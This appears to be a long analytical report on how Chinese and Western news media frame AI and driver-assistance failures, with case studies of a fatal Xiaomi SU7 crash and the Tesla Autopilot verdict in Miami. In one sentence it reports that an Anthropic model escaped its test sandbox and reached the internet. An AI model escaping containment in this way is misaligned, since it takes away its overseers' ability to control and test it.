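# How Chinese and Western Media Report AI Failures, and What It Means for Cooperation on Safety

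## How news is made in China and the West, and what a frame is

An AI failure is an event in which an AI or automated system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts against its operators' intentions. For example, a driverless taxi stalls across a junction, or an AI model escapes its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which its makers test it. Few people witness such events and fewer can read the logs, so almost everyone learns about them from the news. Chinese and Western newsrooms work under different owners, laws and pressures, and these differences have effects outside journalism. The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems and have begun to discuss how to warn each other of serious incidents. Officials in each country get part of their picture of the other from its press.

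### Frames

Researchers who compare news stories usually look for frames, and many start from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman wrote that framing means picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, or easier to notice and remember. A frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy, though a story may leave some of these out. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war. The problem was a civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were godless aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

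A frame need not contain anything false. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was worded as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was worded as letting 400 die. Omissions also influence readers, because most do not supply a cause or a cure that the writer left out. A checklist for reporters from Resolve Philly (2022), a journalism organisation in Philadelphia, includes the question of whether leaving out a cause hides who is accountable.

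For AI failures, Entman's scheme turns into four questions:

- What failed?
- Who gets the blame?
- What remedy does the writer propose?
- What does the writer say about the rival country?

Blame covers both cause and moral judgement, which tend to appear together in accident reporting. This report adds the question about the rival country to Entman's list because a story about a crash in Wuhan or San Francisco can also contain a judgement of China or America.

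In an invented example, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) turns right on a wet evening and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The car braked late, the cyclist had crossed on amber, and the operator's remote staff took forty seconds to notice the collision.

One newspaper leads with the forty seconds. It adds that this is the company's third collision of the year, quotes a former engineer who says managers cut testing to put more cars on the road, and ends with a councillor who wants the permit withdrawn. A second newspaper leads with the ambulance, which arrived in six minutes. It reports that the cyclist is in stable condition, that it was raining and the light was amber, and that the company promises a software update. It also quotes an expert who says operators in the rival country have had worse accidents.

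Both stories are accurate. A reader of the forty-seconds story learns that supervision failed, that managers are to blame and that the city should act. The story does not mention other countries. A reader of the ambulance story could finish it without thinking that the machine had failed at all. That story blames the weather and the cyclist, and gives the impression that a remedy is already on its way and that things are worse abroad.

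Either kind of story could come from China or the West. A Californian operator's press release would look a lot like the ambulance story, and Chinese magazine reporters have written stories like the first. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader. He also warns that counting positive and negative statements as if they all had equal weight can misrepresent what readers take away, a caution that applies to statistics on the tone of AI news.

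### Who publishes in China

China's news system centres on state outlets, which the party or government owns and directs: the news agency Xinhua, the party newspaper People's Daily, the broadcaster CCTV and the tabloid Global Times. Ministries also publish papers, such as the science ministry's Science and Technology Daily. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, draws on that paper and on Yuyuan Tantian, a CCTV commentary channel that China-watchers read for the leadership's views on the United States.

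The Paper, a Shanghai news site, is harder to classify. Lingua Sinica's *The Paper* quotes the media scholar Fang Kecheng, who said it has "the face of commercial media, and the heart of Party media". Its owner, Shanghai United Media Group, had revenue of nearly 5.5 billion yuan in 2025. According to State Media Monitor's *Shanghai United Media Group (SUMG)* (2025, updated August 2026), the group's units sign two agreements every year, one on business results and one on the political line of their coverage. People the Monitor interviewed considered The Paper more permissive than its sister titles, especially in investigations, but under the same Party control.

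Commercial outlets get most of their income from readers and advertising. Some are business titles, such as the magazine Caixin or the technology site 36Kr; others specialise in long investigations. The label "commercial" refers more to how an outlet earns money than to who owns it. Southern Weekly, which the China Media Project calls a commercial newspaper, belongs to a party-run group in Guangdong, while an entrepreneur owns most of the company behind People magazine. Counting Southern Weekly as commercial and The Paper as state is partly convention. CIMA's *Managed liberalization* (2015) explains that commercial papers must still follow propaganda directives and that party committees appoint newspapers' chief editors.

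These outlets can still be tough on technology companies. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* covers 23 influential investigations that appeared on WeChat, China's main social media app, between 2019 and 2023. The best known is People's account of food-delivery riders who risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. Two delivery companies promised changes after it spread. The sample is weak evidence about the average story because it is small and was chosen for influence, and Sixth Tone belongs to the Shanghai group. But it does show that Chinese journalists sometimes blame the company. According to the study, an investigation is more likely to change something when it fits what regulators already want.

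WeChat also carries thousands of accounts that are closer to trade newsletters than to newspapers. AI Era, one of the large ones on artificial intelligence, depends on publishing quickly and on excitement about new models, and it draws much of its material from English-language papers and posts. Many Chinese readers first learn of an American AI failure from an account like this.

Chinese outlets also write for foreigners, as Global Times does in English and People's Daily does in Japanese. The Hoover Institution's *China's Influence and American Interests* traces such external propaganda back to the 1950s, and it remains an organised effort. Bandurski (2026) describes a forum in Cyprus in October 2025, run by the Chinese embassy and the state broadcasting group, whose closing declaration called the media "promoters of inter-civilization dialogue". The text often shows who the intended reader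 is. Xinhua's English dispatch on car-accident rumours, *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), explains that BYD and Xiaomi are Chinese brands, which readers in China already know. An English Global Times article is therefore good evidence of what its editors want foreigners to think, but much weaker evidence of what people in China read that day, which has to be checked in the Chinese-language coverage.

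### Orders, caution and what sells

Three forces push a Chinese story in a given direction, and from outside they look much alike.

A directive is an instruction from party or state officials on whether and how to cover an event. Sarah Cook reported in *China Media Bulletin* in 2017 that Freedom House had analysed more than 500 leaked directives. The vast majority restricted coverage, for example by telling editors to delete an article or not to send reporters. A larger set has since been published, and HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes it as 718 directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020.

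Chinese media have a separate routine for covering accidents, which *Breaking Beijing's Script* (Parete, 2025) dates to a 2008 media policy. Officials order commercial reporters away from the scene, Xinhua issues a standard text, and outlets at every level repeat it. The coverage emphasizes rescue work and includes little about how or why the accident happened. When four tour boats capsized in Guizhou in May 2025 and ten people died, Xinhua's headline was about Xi Jinping's instructions. Some reporting on causes still appears, and in this case one Shanghai outlet reported that the managers of the scenic area had ignored a weather alert.

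Officials also supply finished articles. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found near-identical government texts in party and commercial newspapers on 90 percent of days from 2012 to 2022. Commercial websites carry them too. *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief on the study from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that about a tenth of the homepage articles on the portal Sina.com between 2012 and 2019 came from such texts.

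Editors and bloggers often censor themselves without being ordered to. They guess what the authorities will punish, based on what has happened to others, and stay well short of it. In August 2026 Chinese police publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses. Xinhua reported that several of the accused had claimed that self-driving systems had hit or killed people. Most of those involved in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one may face criminal charges. Police said the claims were invented, and they may well have been, but someone with shaky phone footage of a real crash cannot be sure beforehand how the police will see it. Professional reporters also run risks. Chengdu authorities detained two independent journalists in February 2026, days after they had published a corruption exposé, according to *China Monitor #3*, a bulletin from CECC, a US government commission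 on China. Both later got bail.

Chinese media also have a commercial reason to run patriotic stories, which draw readers. A story in which American technology fails and Chinese technology copes is almost inevitably patriotic. ChinaTalk writes that the national pride in coverage of an American AI failure in July 2026 was "not necessarily Beijing's explicit directive", because Chinese media know that nationalism sells.

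If a commercial site runs a gloating piece about a robotaxi breakdown in San Francisco, the editor may have been ordered to print it, chosen it as a safe topic in a tense week, or simply wanted the clicks. The headline would be the same in each case. Over 60 percent of the scripted articles in the Stanford brief concern nationalism and politics, so patriotic copy is where ordered and voluntary writing overlap most. Matching texts can reveal a reprint, but not an order given by phone or a story that nobody dared to write. Leaks help only a little. Cook noted in 2017 that they were already getting rarer, and China Digital Times, the Californian site that archives them, warns that officials sometimes give directives orally, that its wording may be inexact and that some orders apply to only one place or industry. Without a leaked order or a matching text, anyone who says the censors wanted a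 story is guessing, and the organisations doing this work, most of them critics of Chinese censorship, may be inclined to make that guess.

### Pressures on Western newsrooms

Western reporters do not get daily instructions from a propaganda department, but they have other reasons to tell a story one way. Their outlets compete for attention, which favors a frightening headline over a dull one that may be more accurate. They also report failures rather than normal operation, so a robotaxi that hits a fire engine gets several stories while a hundred thousand uneventful rides get none.

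Sources matter at least as much. In the United States, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal emails and test records, and lawyers for the injured readily point reporters to them. Unhappy employees also leak material. Both kinds of material point to a culprit, usually a manager who knew about the problem. Researchers writing in Sixth Tone found that American and European media take more interest than Chinese media in regulators and big lawsuits, while Chinese outlets seldom follow such matters before an official decision. If the same is true of accidents, Western media may name a suspect long before Chinese media do, but they may also get it wrong.

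Without a lawsuit or a leak, reporters depend on the company because only it has the logs. In April 2026 the public learned from Anthropic's technical documentation that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test sandbox and reached the internet. A company that discloses its own failure deserves some credit, but it also decides how the failure is first described. Chinese state media also depend on companies for information. After an electric car burned in Jiangxi in June 2026, Xinhua relayed the carmaker's statement that its data showed the battery working normally.

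Partisan division also shapes coverage, especially in the United States, where an outlet's audience may already hold a view on technology billionaires, regulation or China. Agreement among politicians can narrow coverage just as effectively. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Entman recalls, American news offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions first and war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly mentioned because nobody powerful in Washington was arguing for it, rather than because of censorship.

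"Western media" is a loose term that covers different systems. American outlets are mostly private and have strong legal protection for speech. Many European countries have large public broadcasters and stricter libel laws, and their courts release fewer company documents. German and American reports on a Tesla crash can differ considerably, so a pattern in American coverage should not be called Western without European examples.

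### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. As a rule of thumb, Zhao (2026) writes in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, safety is about a system harming its surroundings, while security is about something in the surroundings harming the system. A self-driving car whose cameras cannot handle glare has a safety problem even if every part works as designed. If a hacker gets into the car's software, that is a security problem, and it may also become a safety problem if it makes the car drive dangerously. Chinese engineers know the difference, but their documents tend to call both *anquan* risks. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, would like them to use a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

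In politics, *anquan* can also cover "content security", meaning control over politically sensitive material. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, therefore translates it as "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear. Chinese standards released in March 2025 list 31 safety and security risks for AI developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The China Media Project concludes that political control comes first whenever Chinese officials speak of AI safety, but that seems too strong as a general rule. Sheehan found that a major party document of July 2024 placed AI *anquan* next to food safety, drug safety and disaster relief, and covered AI-generated content in a different section, so the word plainly referred to public safety there.

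The word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", is central to Chinese official language on AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI as a security issue, includes a table of key terms from Chinese texts. In that table, *anquan* is linked to more of the other terms than any other word, including "artificial intelligence", and is translated only as "safety".

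Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", a Chinese headline about an AI *anquan* incident may be about an accident, which calls for better engineering, or an attack, which calls for defences and may involve a foreign culprit. A translator has to choose between the two. When Yuyuan Tantian published a commentary on American AI companies in August 2026, the newsletter Sinocism translated *anquan* in a key passage as "security". ChinaTalk preferred "safety", arguing that the author was responding to a Western debate about AI safety. Readers of the two English versions would have formed different ideas of what the Chinese side was objecting to.

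## What large samples of AI news show

A few headlines can make any country's press seem fearful or enthusiastic about AI, so some researchers compare averages across thousands of articles. They have found that big American newspapers are more critical of AI than English-language newspapers in China. The reasons for this difference are much less clear, and the samples contain little Chinese-language news and few reports of failures.

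### The morals of AI stories

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied twelve English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They searched an archive for articles from January 2022 to September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and found 48,201. They then used the language model GPT-4o to list three central topics for each article, and kept the 8,924 articles that had AI as a central topic. For comparison, they added 4,000 of the rejected articles, a thousand from each region, for a total of 12,924.

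GPT-4o and a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarised the "moral" of every article in one sentence, then reduced it to a few keywords. To take two invented examples, a report on software that spots tumours early might get the moral "New tools save lives when doctors embrace them" and the keywords *innovation* and *progress*. A report on a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice might get "Companies must answer for what they sell to children" and the keywords *accountability* and *safety*. The researchers put thirteen keywords in a caution group and ten in an innovation group.

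A moral is close to the judgement in Entman's definition of a frame, but it need not include a cause or a culprit. The method is also fairly rough. In a check of 100 articles, human readers found 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly to moderately. Because *trust*, *security* and *responsibility* all count as caution, an article that praises a company for its responsible AI can be placed in the caution group.

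North American stories leaned towards *skepticism*, *risk*, *exploitation*, *greed* and *bias*, while stories from the other regions had more *development*, *prosperity* and *cooperation*. The models also rated tone, and classed 33.1 percent of North American AI articles as negative, against 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other three regions. In the comparison articles, which mostly mention AI only in passing, the figures were 40.8 percent for North America and 14.9 to 24.5 percent elsewhere. The negative North American AI articles were concentrated in politics, law, media and entertainment, while articles on health care, finance and computer chips were mostly more positive.

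### What the adjustment for tone can prove

North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman compared articles of the same tone (negative, neutral or positive), the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out any single newspaper. They conclude that North American caution about AI largely reflects a general habit of negative reporting rather than special worry about this technology.

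That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, the models rated how each article represented AI, not how gloomy it was overall. A story that represents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral too, so adjusting for that rating partly removes what the researchers wanted to explain. Similarly, if restaurants in one city drew more complaints than those in another, comparing only restaurants with equal star ratings would remove most of the gap, but that would not show that the first city's diners were grumpier.

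The comparison articles have the same weakness. The models answered the same question about AI for these articles, and a "negative" rating is hard to interpret when an article barely mentions AI. A random sample of ordinary news, rated for overall tone, would have been a better test of whether North American papers are negative about everything.

The pooled figures also obscure how the Chinese outlets differ. The regression tables in the appendix show that these outlets had the lowest share of negative articles about AI outside North America (12.8 percent) but the highest in the comparison group (24.5 percent). Their AI articles were therefore about half as likely to be negative as their other articles, a much bigger difference than in North America. After the adjustment for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the Middle East almost disappears, but more than half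 of the gap between North America and China remains, measured in log-odds, the scale the statistical model uses. General habits of tone therefore explain the Chinese difference less well than the others.

None of this measures what AI systems did. If American products caused more visible harm in those years, or American courts released more documents about it, a higher share of negative stories might simply have been accurate reporting. Piper and Pearman say that their analysis does not establish causes.

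### Is China or North America the exception?

In the same regression tables, slightly over half of the Chinese AI articles were positive, compared with nearly three in five in India and the Middle East and about a quarter in North America. Party control of the media may well make Chinese coverage more positive, but something else can evidently produce the same result, since Beijing does not control outlets such as the Times of India.

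A country's economic position may help explain how its newspapers cover AI. Bárbara Mota's study of 6,829 articles from 2010 to 2024 in twelve newspapers, half from the global North and half from the South, found distinct patterns in the two groups (described in Freie Universität Berlin, 2026). People in the North use AI at about twice the rate of people in the South. Editors may have more reason to write about growth where a technology still looks like a way to catch up, though a comparison of newspapers cannot confirm this.

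Piper and Pearman cite one earlier large-scale comparison, by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), which covered twelve countries and also found North American news relatively negative. Even so, two thirds of the North American AI articles in Piper and Pearman's own sample were positive or neutral. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found that they mostly describe positive portrayals.

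A North American result also does not hold for the West as a whole. Piper and Pearman included no European outlet. The media-analysis company Carma studied 12,000 articles from 2025 and found European coverage more cautious than coverage in the Americas or Asia. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that 57 percent of the articles worldwide were positive and that chief executives were the most visible commentators. Carma sells this kind of analysis, so its figures deserve less weight than the academic ones, but they are among the few for 2025.

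### Two newspapers and a rivalry

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared 3,055 texts from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post. They combined manual coding with software that searched for words from prepared lists and for names of countries, companies and people. Both newspapers portrayed AI as powerful and versatile. The Washington Post seemed more critical, while the South China Morning Post presented AI as a driver of economic growth and global influence. The study was published in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, so it covers a quieter period of AI news.

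Its Chinese half has the same problem as Piper and Pearman's, where "China" means the South China Morning Post and China Daily. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that the technology group Alibaba bought in 2016, supplied 986 of the 1,686 Chinese AI articles. It is neither a state outlet nor a typical mainland commercial outlet, and its owner develops AI models. China Daily is a state outlet that writes largely for foreigners. A difference between these two newspapers and the New York Times may have little to do with what mainland readers see.

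In *Digital technology races between China and the US*, Xie and Jiang (2025) examined 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2023. They found a growing "techno-nationalism", in which the newspapers present Chinese advances as a matter of national security and competition. Xie and Jiang, who both work at universities in Shanghai, also accuse the United States of double standards, a judgement that does not follow from counting articles. The rise in security themes is easier to believe, since the US government repeatedly restricted Chinese technology companies in those years and newspapers report what governments do. A matching count of how Chinese newspapers write about American technology would be useful, but these studies do not include one.

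### Fear and criticism in Chinese media

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) make a stronger claim about China in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies of public attitudes. They write that risk was "almost entirely absent" from Chinese state-aligned media and credit the finding to Carolijn van Noort, but her study does not support it.

van Noort (2022), in *On the use of pride, hope and fear*, watched 50 English-language YouTube videos from CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster. They were the first 50 that YouTube listed under "Artificial Intelligence" on one day in March 2021. Pride and hope were prominent: the videos celebrated smart airports and bullet trains, and presented China as catching up with America or already ahead. But they also discussed lost jobs, data privacy and deepfakes. One showed Elon Musk predicting that AI would make jobs pointless,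 and another had the title "Rise of Artificial Intelligence: friend or foe?"

Van Noort found that the videos lacked criticism of the state. They did not examine the government's access to citizens' data, and they answered worries about facial recognition with stories of missing people found and criminals caught. One presenter shifted the discussion from AI to American fears by asking whether the United States was "really scared" of Chinese progress. The fifty videos were all for foreign viewers, and because a search ranking selected them, they cannot show how common any of this was.

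Chinese-language investigations look much darker. The 23 WeChat articles that Sixth Tone discussed come from *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (Ji, Kuai and Zamith, 2024), which describes the overall picture as predominantly dystopian. Some are about people who let dating apps calculate their partners or who work under automated surveillance. One is a state outlet's investigation of a technology company. Reporters for Half Moon Talk, a magazine published by Xinhua, used several phones to order the same ride from the taxi app Didi. In five of twelve tests, the app showed iPhone users a higher fare, though the difference was often less than half a yuan.

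The researchers searched for "AI" and "algorithm" and got more than 45,000 results. They took eleven investigations from near the top, then found twelve more through the accounts that had published the first eleven. They deliberately left out press releases and ordinary news, so comparing these articles with an average day's output of the Wall Street Journal would be unfair.

The investigations are more useful as evidence of whom Chinese reporters can blame. Ji and colleagues found that nearly all the investigations criticised private companies, hardly any looked at the government's use of algorithms, and most portrayed the state as a protector. One article on addictive apps presented China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms as a pioneering solution without discussing how officials drafted them or whether they had drawbacks. Investigative reporters in the United States more often look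 for discrimination, as in ProPublica's 2016 report on software that rated Black defendants as more likely to reoffend.

The same research suggests why a Chinese report on a technical failure might not identify its cause. According to Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Journalists, An Uphill Battle to Scrutinize AI*, most of the reporters came from social or business journalism, and newsrooms had little money to hire people who could test an algorithm. When Lai Youxuan reported People's story on delivery riders, most of the engineers she approached at the two companies refused to talk, citing confidentiality. Outside experts can help with the technical side but may not know the particular system.

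### Missing languages and missing failures

No study here measures the tone of AI news across a large sample of Chinese-language outlets. English-speaking countries dominate the research that Sanguinetti reviewed, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in six countries but does not include China. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists about how they report on AI. Interviews can show how reporters see their work, but not how much critical news they publish. The material for a larger study exists, since *The Pivot Towards Self*, which is not about AI, uses 42,472 articles published between 2013 and 2025 by 16 WeChat accounts for in-depth reporting.

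The samples also miss most of the events that matter for incident reporting. Piper and Pearman's sample ends in September 2024, so it includes no failures from 2025 or 2026. Their search would also have missed some failures within that period, because a crash report may mention "Autopilot" or "driver assistance" without using the term "AI".

Even a newer sample would not show why an outlet has a low share of negative AI stories. Its editors may print few reports of failures, or they may print many and word them mildly. For a foreign government that wants to know whether something has gone wrong, a mild report is far better than none. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to start from a list of known failures and look up, in both languages, what each outlet published about them.

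## Deaths under driver assistance: Xiaomi in Anhui and Tesla in Florida

Two fatal crashes allow a small version of that comparison. Both involved driver assistance, software that steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. One crash killed three students in eastern China in March 2025. The other killed a woman in Florida in 2019, and a jury ruled on the case in August 2025. In both, the driver and the software shared control until seconds before impact, so reporters could plausibly blame either.

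### The crash near Tongling

On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students were driving from Hubei province to Anhui, where they planned to sit a public-sector job exam the next day. Their car was an SU7, the first electric model from the phone maker Xiaomi. The driver had switched on Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which controls speed and changes lanes on motorways. At about 10:44 pm, near the city of Tongling, they reached roadworks where barriers closed their lane and sent traffic to the other side of the road.

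Xiaomi published part of the car's log three days later. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, a translation of a 36Kr article, goes through it second by second. The car alerted the driver that her hands were off the wheel. Eight minutes later, it signalled an obstacle and began to slow down from 116 km/h. She took over within about a second, turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31 percent. The car hit a concrete post at about 97 km/h and burned down to its frame, and all three students died.

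*三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) ("Three questions about the terrible Xiaomi SU7 crash"), a newspaper page drawn mostly from The Paper's reporting, reports that the alert came about 64 metres before the barrier. At 116 km/h, that gave the driver about two seconds. On a dry road, full braking stops a car from that speed in roughly 60 metres, so a computer that braked hard at once might just have stopped the car in time. A driver who took one second to react and then braked perfectly would still have hit the post at around 80 km/h. These calculations assume the 64-metre figure is right, and 36Kr estimated the distance at between 60 and 130 metres.

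The log does not show why the car did not brake hard by itself. Xiaomi said the SU7's automatic emergency braking works at up to 135 km/h but does not respond to traffic cones, water barriers or rocks, according to *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire* (Zhang, 2025) in the business outlet Yicai. Xiaomi added that comparable systems have the same limits.

The families' allegations were mostly about what happened after the impact. People who said they were relatives wrote online that the car had exploded and that the doors would not unlock. Xiaomi denied that the battery had caught fire spontaneously and blamed the force of the collision. It said it could not tell whether the doors had failed to unlock because it had not had access to the wreck. In *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, a spokesperson told Shen that all four doors had mechanical emergency handles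 inside that work without power. The make of the battery was also unclear. Xiaomi fitted the standard SU7 with cells from either BYD's battery company or CATL. CATL told an investor that the battery was not its own, while staff on a BYD helpline could not give reporters an answer.

No independent forensic report on the Tongling car appears to be public, so the best technical account is still a partial log that the manufacturer selected, plus the opinions of engineers who had not examined the car.

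### Four suspects within a week

Business reporters looked into possible causes of the crash without waiting for the police. On 2 April, another Yicai report, *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash* (Huang, 2025), examined the battery, the electronic door handles, the obstacle-detection software and the marketing. An investor in self-driving companies said that a car able to see 200 metres ahead should have stopped in time. 36Kr's sources expected less of the system. One said that camera-based systems of this kind become much less reliable beyond 60 metres, and that lidar, a laser sensor missing from the standard SU7, would have helped. 36Kr concluded that both the system and the driver had failed. It also reported that some engineers who build such software avoid using it at night.

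State outlets' coverage varied. *Xiaomi releases statement on reportedly fatal accident involving SU7 EV* (2025), an English-language Global Times report, ran in the economy section and opened with the fall in Xiaomi's shares. Most of it relays the company's timeline, but it also includes the relatives' claim about the doors and calls from users of the social media platform Weibo for a thorough investigation. The Paper was more critical. It interviewed Zhu Xichan, a car-safety professor at Tongji University, who said the alert came too late for a driver to respond. He thought NOA should switch itself off when a driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. He also said the driver should have braked harder, and that any brand's battery would have burned after such an impact.

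Some people on social media blamed the driver, claiming that she had held a licence for only three months and had borrowed the car. Her mother told reporters that she had got her licence in July 2022, that the car was a graduation present from her boyfriend, and that she had driven it alone from Wuhan to Foshan several times. Others were angry with Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, who had posted pictures of cherry blossom the day after the crash.

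By late April much of the criticism had shifted to how carmakers advertised their systems. *智驾警钟再被敲响* (2025) ("The alarm over smart driving sounds again"), a Chinese newspaper article, lists carmakers' slogans, including "zero takeover" and a promise that owners could hold meetings while driving. China grades automation from L0 to L5, and nearly all cars on sale were at L2, which requires a human to supervise throughout. The driver's mother said she had urged her daughter not to rely on the system, and that her daughter had replied that the technology was proven.

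It was mainly Chinese journalists who made the crash a story about Chinese industry. 36Kr described a race in which nearly ten million cars with motorway assistance would go on sale in China in 2025. Western financial reporters focused on Xiaomi itself. In *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, for Bloomberg, Lew (2025) quoted an investment banker on the company's growth outlook and mentioned that some drivers trust such systems too much. Lew's comparison with America flatters neither country, since it mentions US investigations into Tesla's software after several crashes.

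These reports do not fit the accident routine that Parete described, with its standard Xinhua text. They also named a suspect before an official verdict, contrary to the idea that Chinese media wait for one. But Yicai and 36Kr did not ask why regulators had tolerated the slogans. Criticizing the advertising was fairly safe, because a former industry minister, whom Yicai quoted, had already attacked "high-level smart driving" gimmicks. Ji and colleagues found the same preference for private targets in earlier investigations.

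No instruction to the media about Tongling is known to have leaked, and nobody has documented posts about it being deleted, but this is only weak evidence that there were no instructions or deletions. People who post about Xiaomi do face a legal risk, and some of the posts are fake. According to Gizchina's *How China's "Black Traffic" Industry Targeted Xiaomi* (2026), police opened a criminal investigation into a group that had used nearly 10,000 fake accounts to smear carmakers since late 2024.

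### Orders, rules and door handles

Orders for the SU7 fell to about 36,000 in April 2025, 55 percent fewer than in March, according to a Deutsche Bank note cited in *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (Bloomberg, in Fortune, 2025). The crash was only one reason. Buyers of a faster version, the SU7 Ultra, were complaining that an expensive carbon-fibre bonnet lacked the promised air ducts. March orders had also been unusually high, at 83,400 by Citi's count, against 53,000 in February.

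Lei Jun first commented publicly on the evening of 1 April, offering condolences and promising that Xiaomi would not evade questions. In a speech to staff in mid-May, he said Xiaomi had thought of itself as a beginner in the car business, while the public expected it to behave like a leading company.

The government acted within weeks. KrASIA's *After fatal SU7 crash, Xiaomi vows to rebuild trust*, also from 36Kr, lists the steps taken by the industry ministry, MIIT:

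- On 16 April it issued rules on what carmakers may call driver assistance, how they present its features and where drivers may use it. A stricter battery standard came out the same day.
- On 8 May it asked for comments on safety standards for door handles.
- On 16 May it finalised a draft rule that would make automatic emergency braking compulsory in all passenger cars.

Ministries rarely write a battery standard in eighteen days, so at least some of this work must have begun before the crash. The rules on naming and promotion look more like a direct response to it.

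In September Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s. According to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), the motorway assistance could fail to recognise or handle "extreme scenarios". Xiaomi corrected the fault by sending the cars a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

On 13 October 2025, an SU7 Ultra struck another car in Chengdu at about 3 am, crossed the central reservation and caught fire. Bystanders could not open the doors, and the fire, rather than the collision, killed the 31-year-old driver. Police suspected him of drunk driving. Published accounts do not link the crash to driver assistance, but it revived the question about doors that Tongling had left unanswered. This time there was a forensic report, which Caixin obtained. City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026) puts the car's speed at 203 km/h three seconds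 before the collision. It was still doing 167 km/h when it hit. Caixin's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door-Handle Safety* (2026) explains that the impact short-circuited the main battery and cut off the low-voltage supply that worked the door releases. The outside handles had no mechanical backup.

Chinese regulators had started drafting door-handle rules after the Tongling crash, and Bloomberg Law's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025) reported that analysts expected the Chengdu death to strengthen the case for them. In January 2026, the authorities in Chengdu held the dead driver fully responsible for the crash there. A week later, on 28 January, the regulators approved the door-handle standard, which requires new cars from 2027 to have mechanical outside handles that still work after a loss of power.

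### The Miami verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

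McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

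The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The second is close to what Zhu proposed for Xiaomi. This list comes from a brief supporting Tesla, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). In it, the Chamber and other business groups reply that none of these safeguards was standard in 2019, and that a car looking for hazards beside the road would sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause collisions. They also point out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Similarly, Xiaomi's log shows the driver in control at the moment of impact. Both disputes are about whether the software had already put the driver in a position from which she or he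 could not recover.

McGee's testimony helped both sides. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that he said he knew the car did not drive itself and doubted that Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's claims had influenced him. But he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake, and told the jury, "I feel like it failed me."

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would leave Tesla owing about $170 million. The appeal still appears to be pending.

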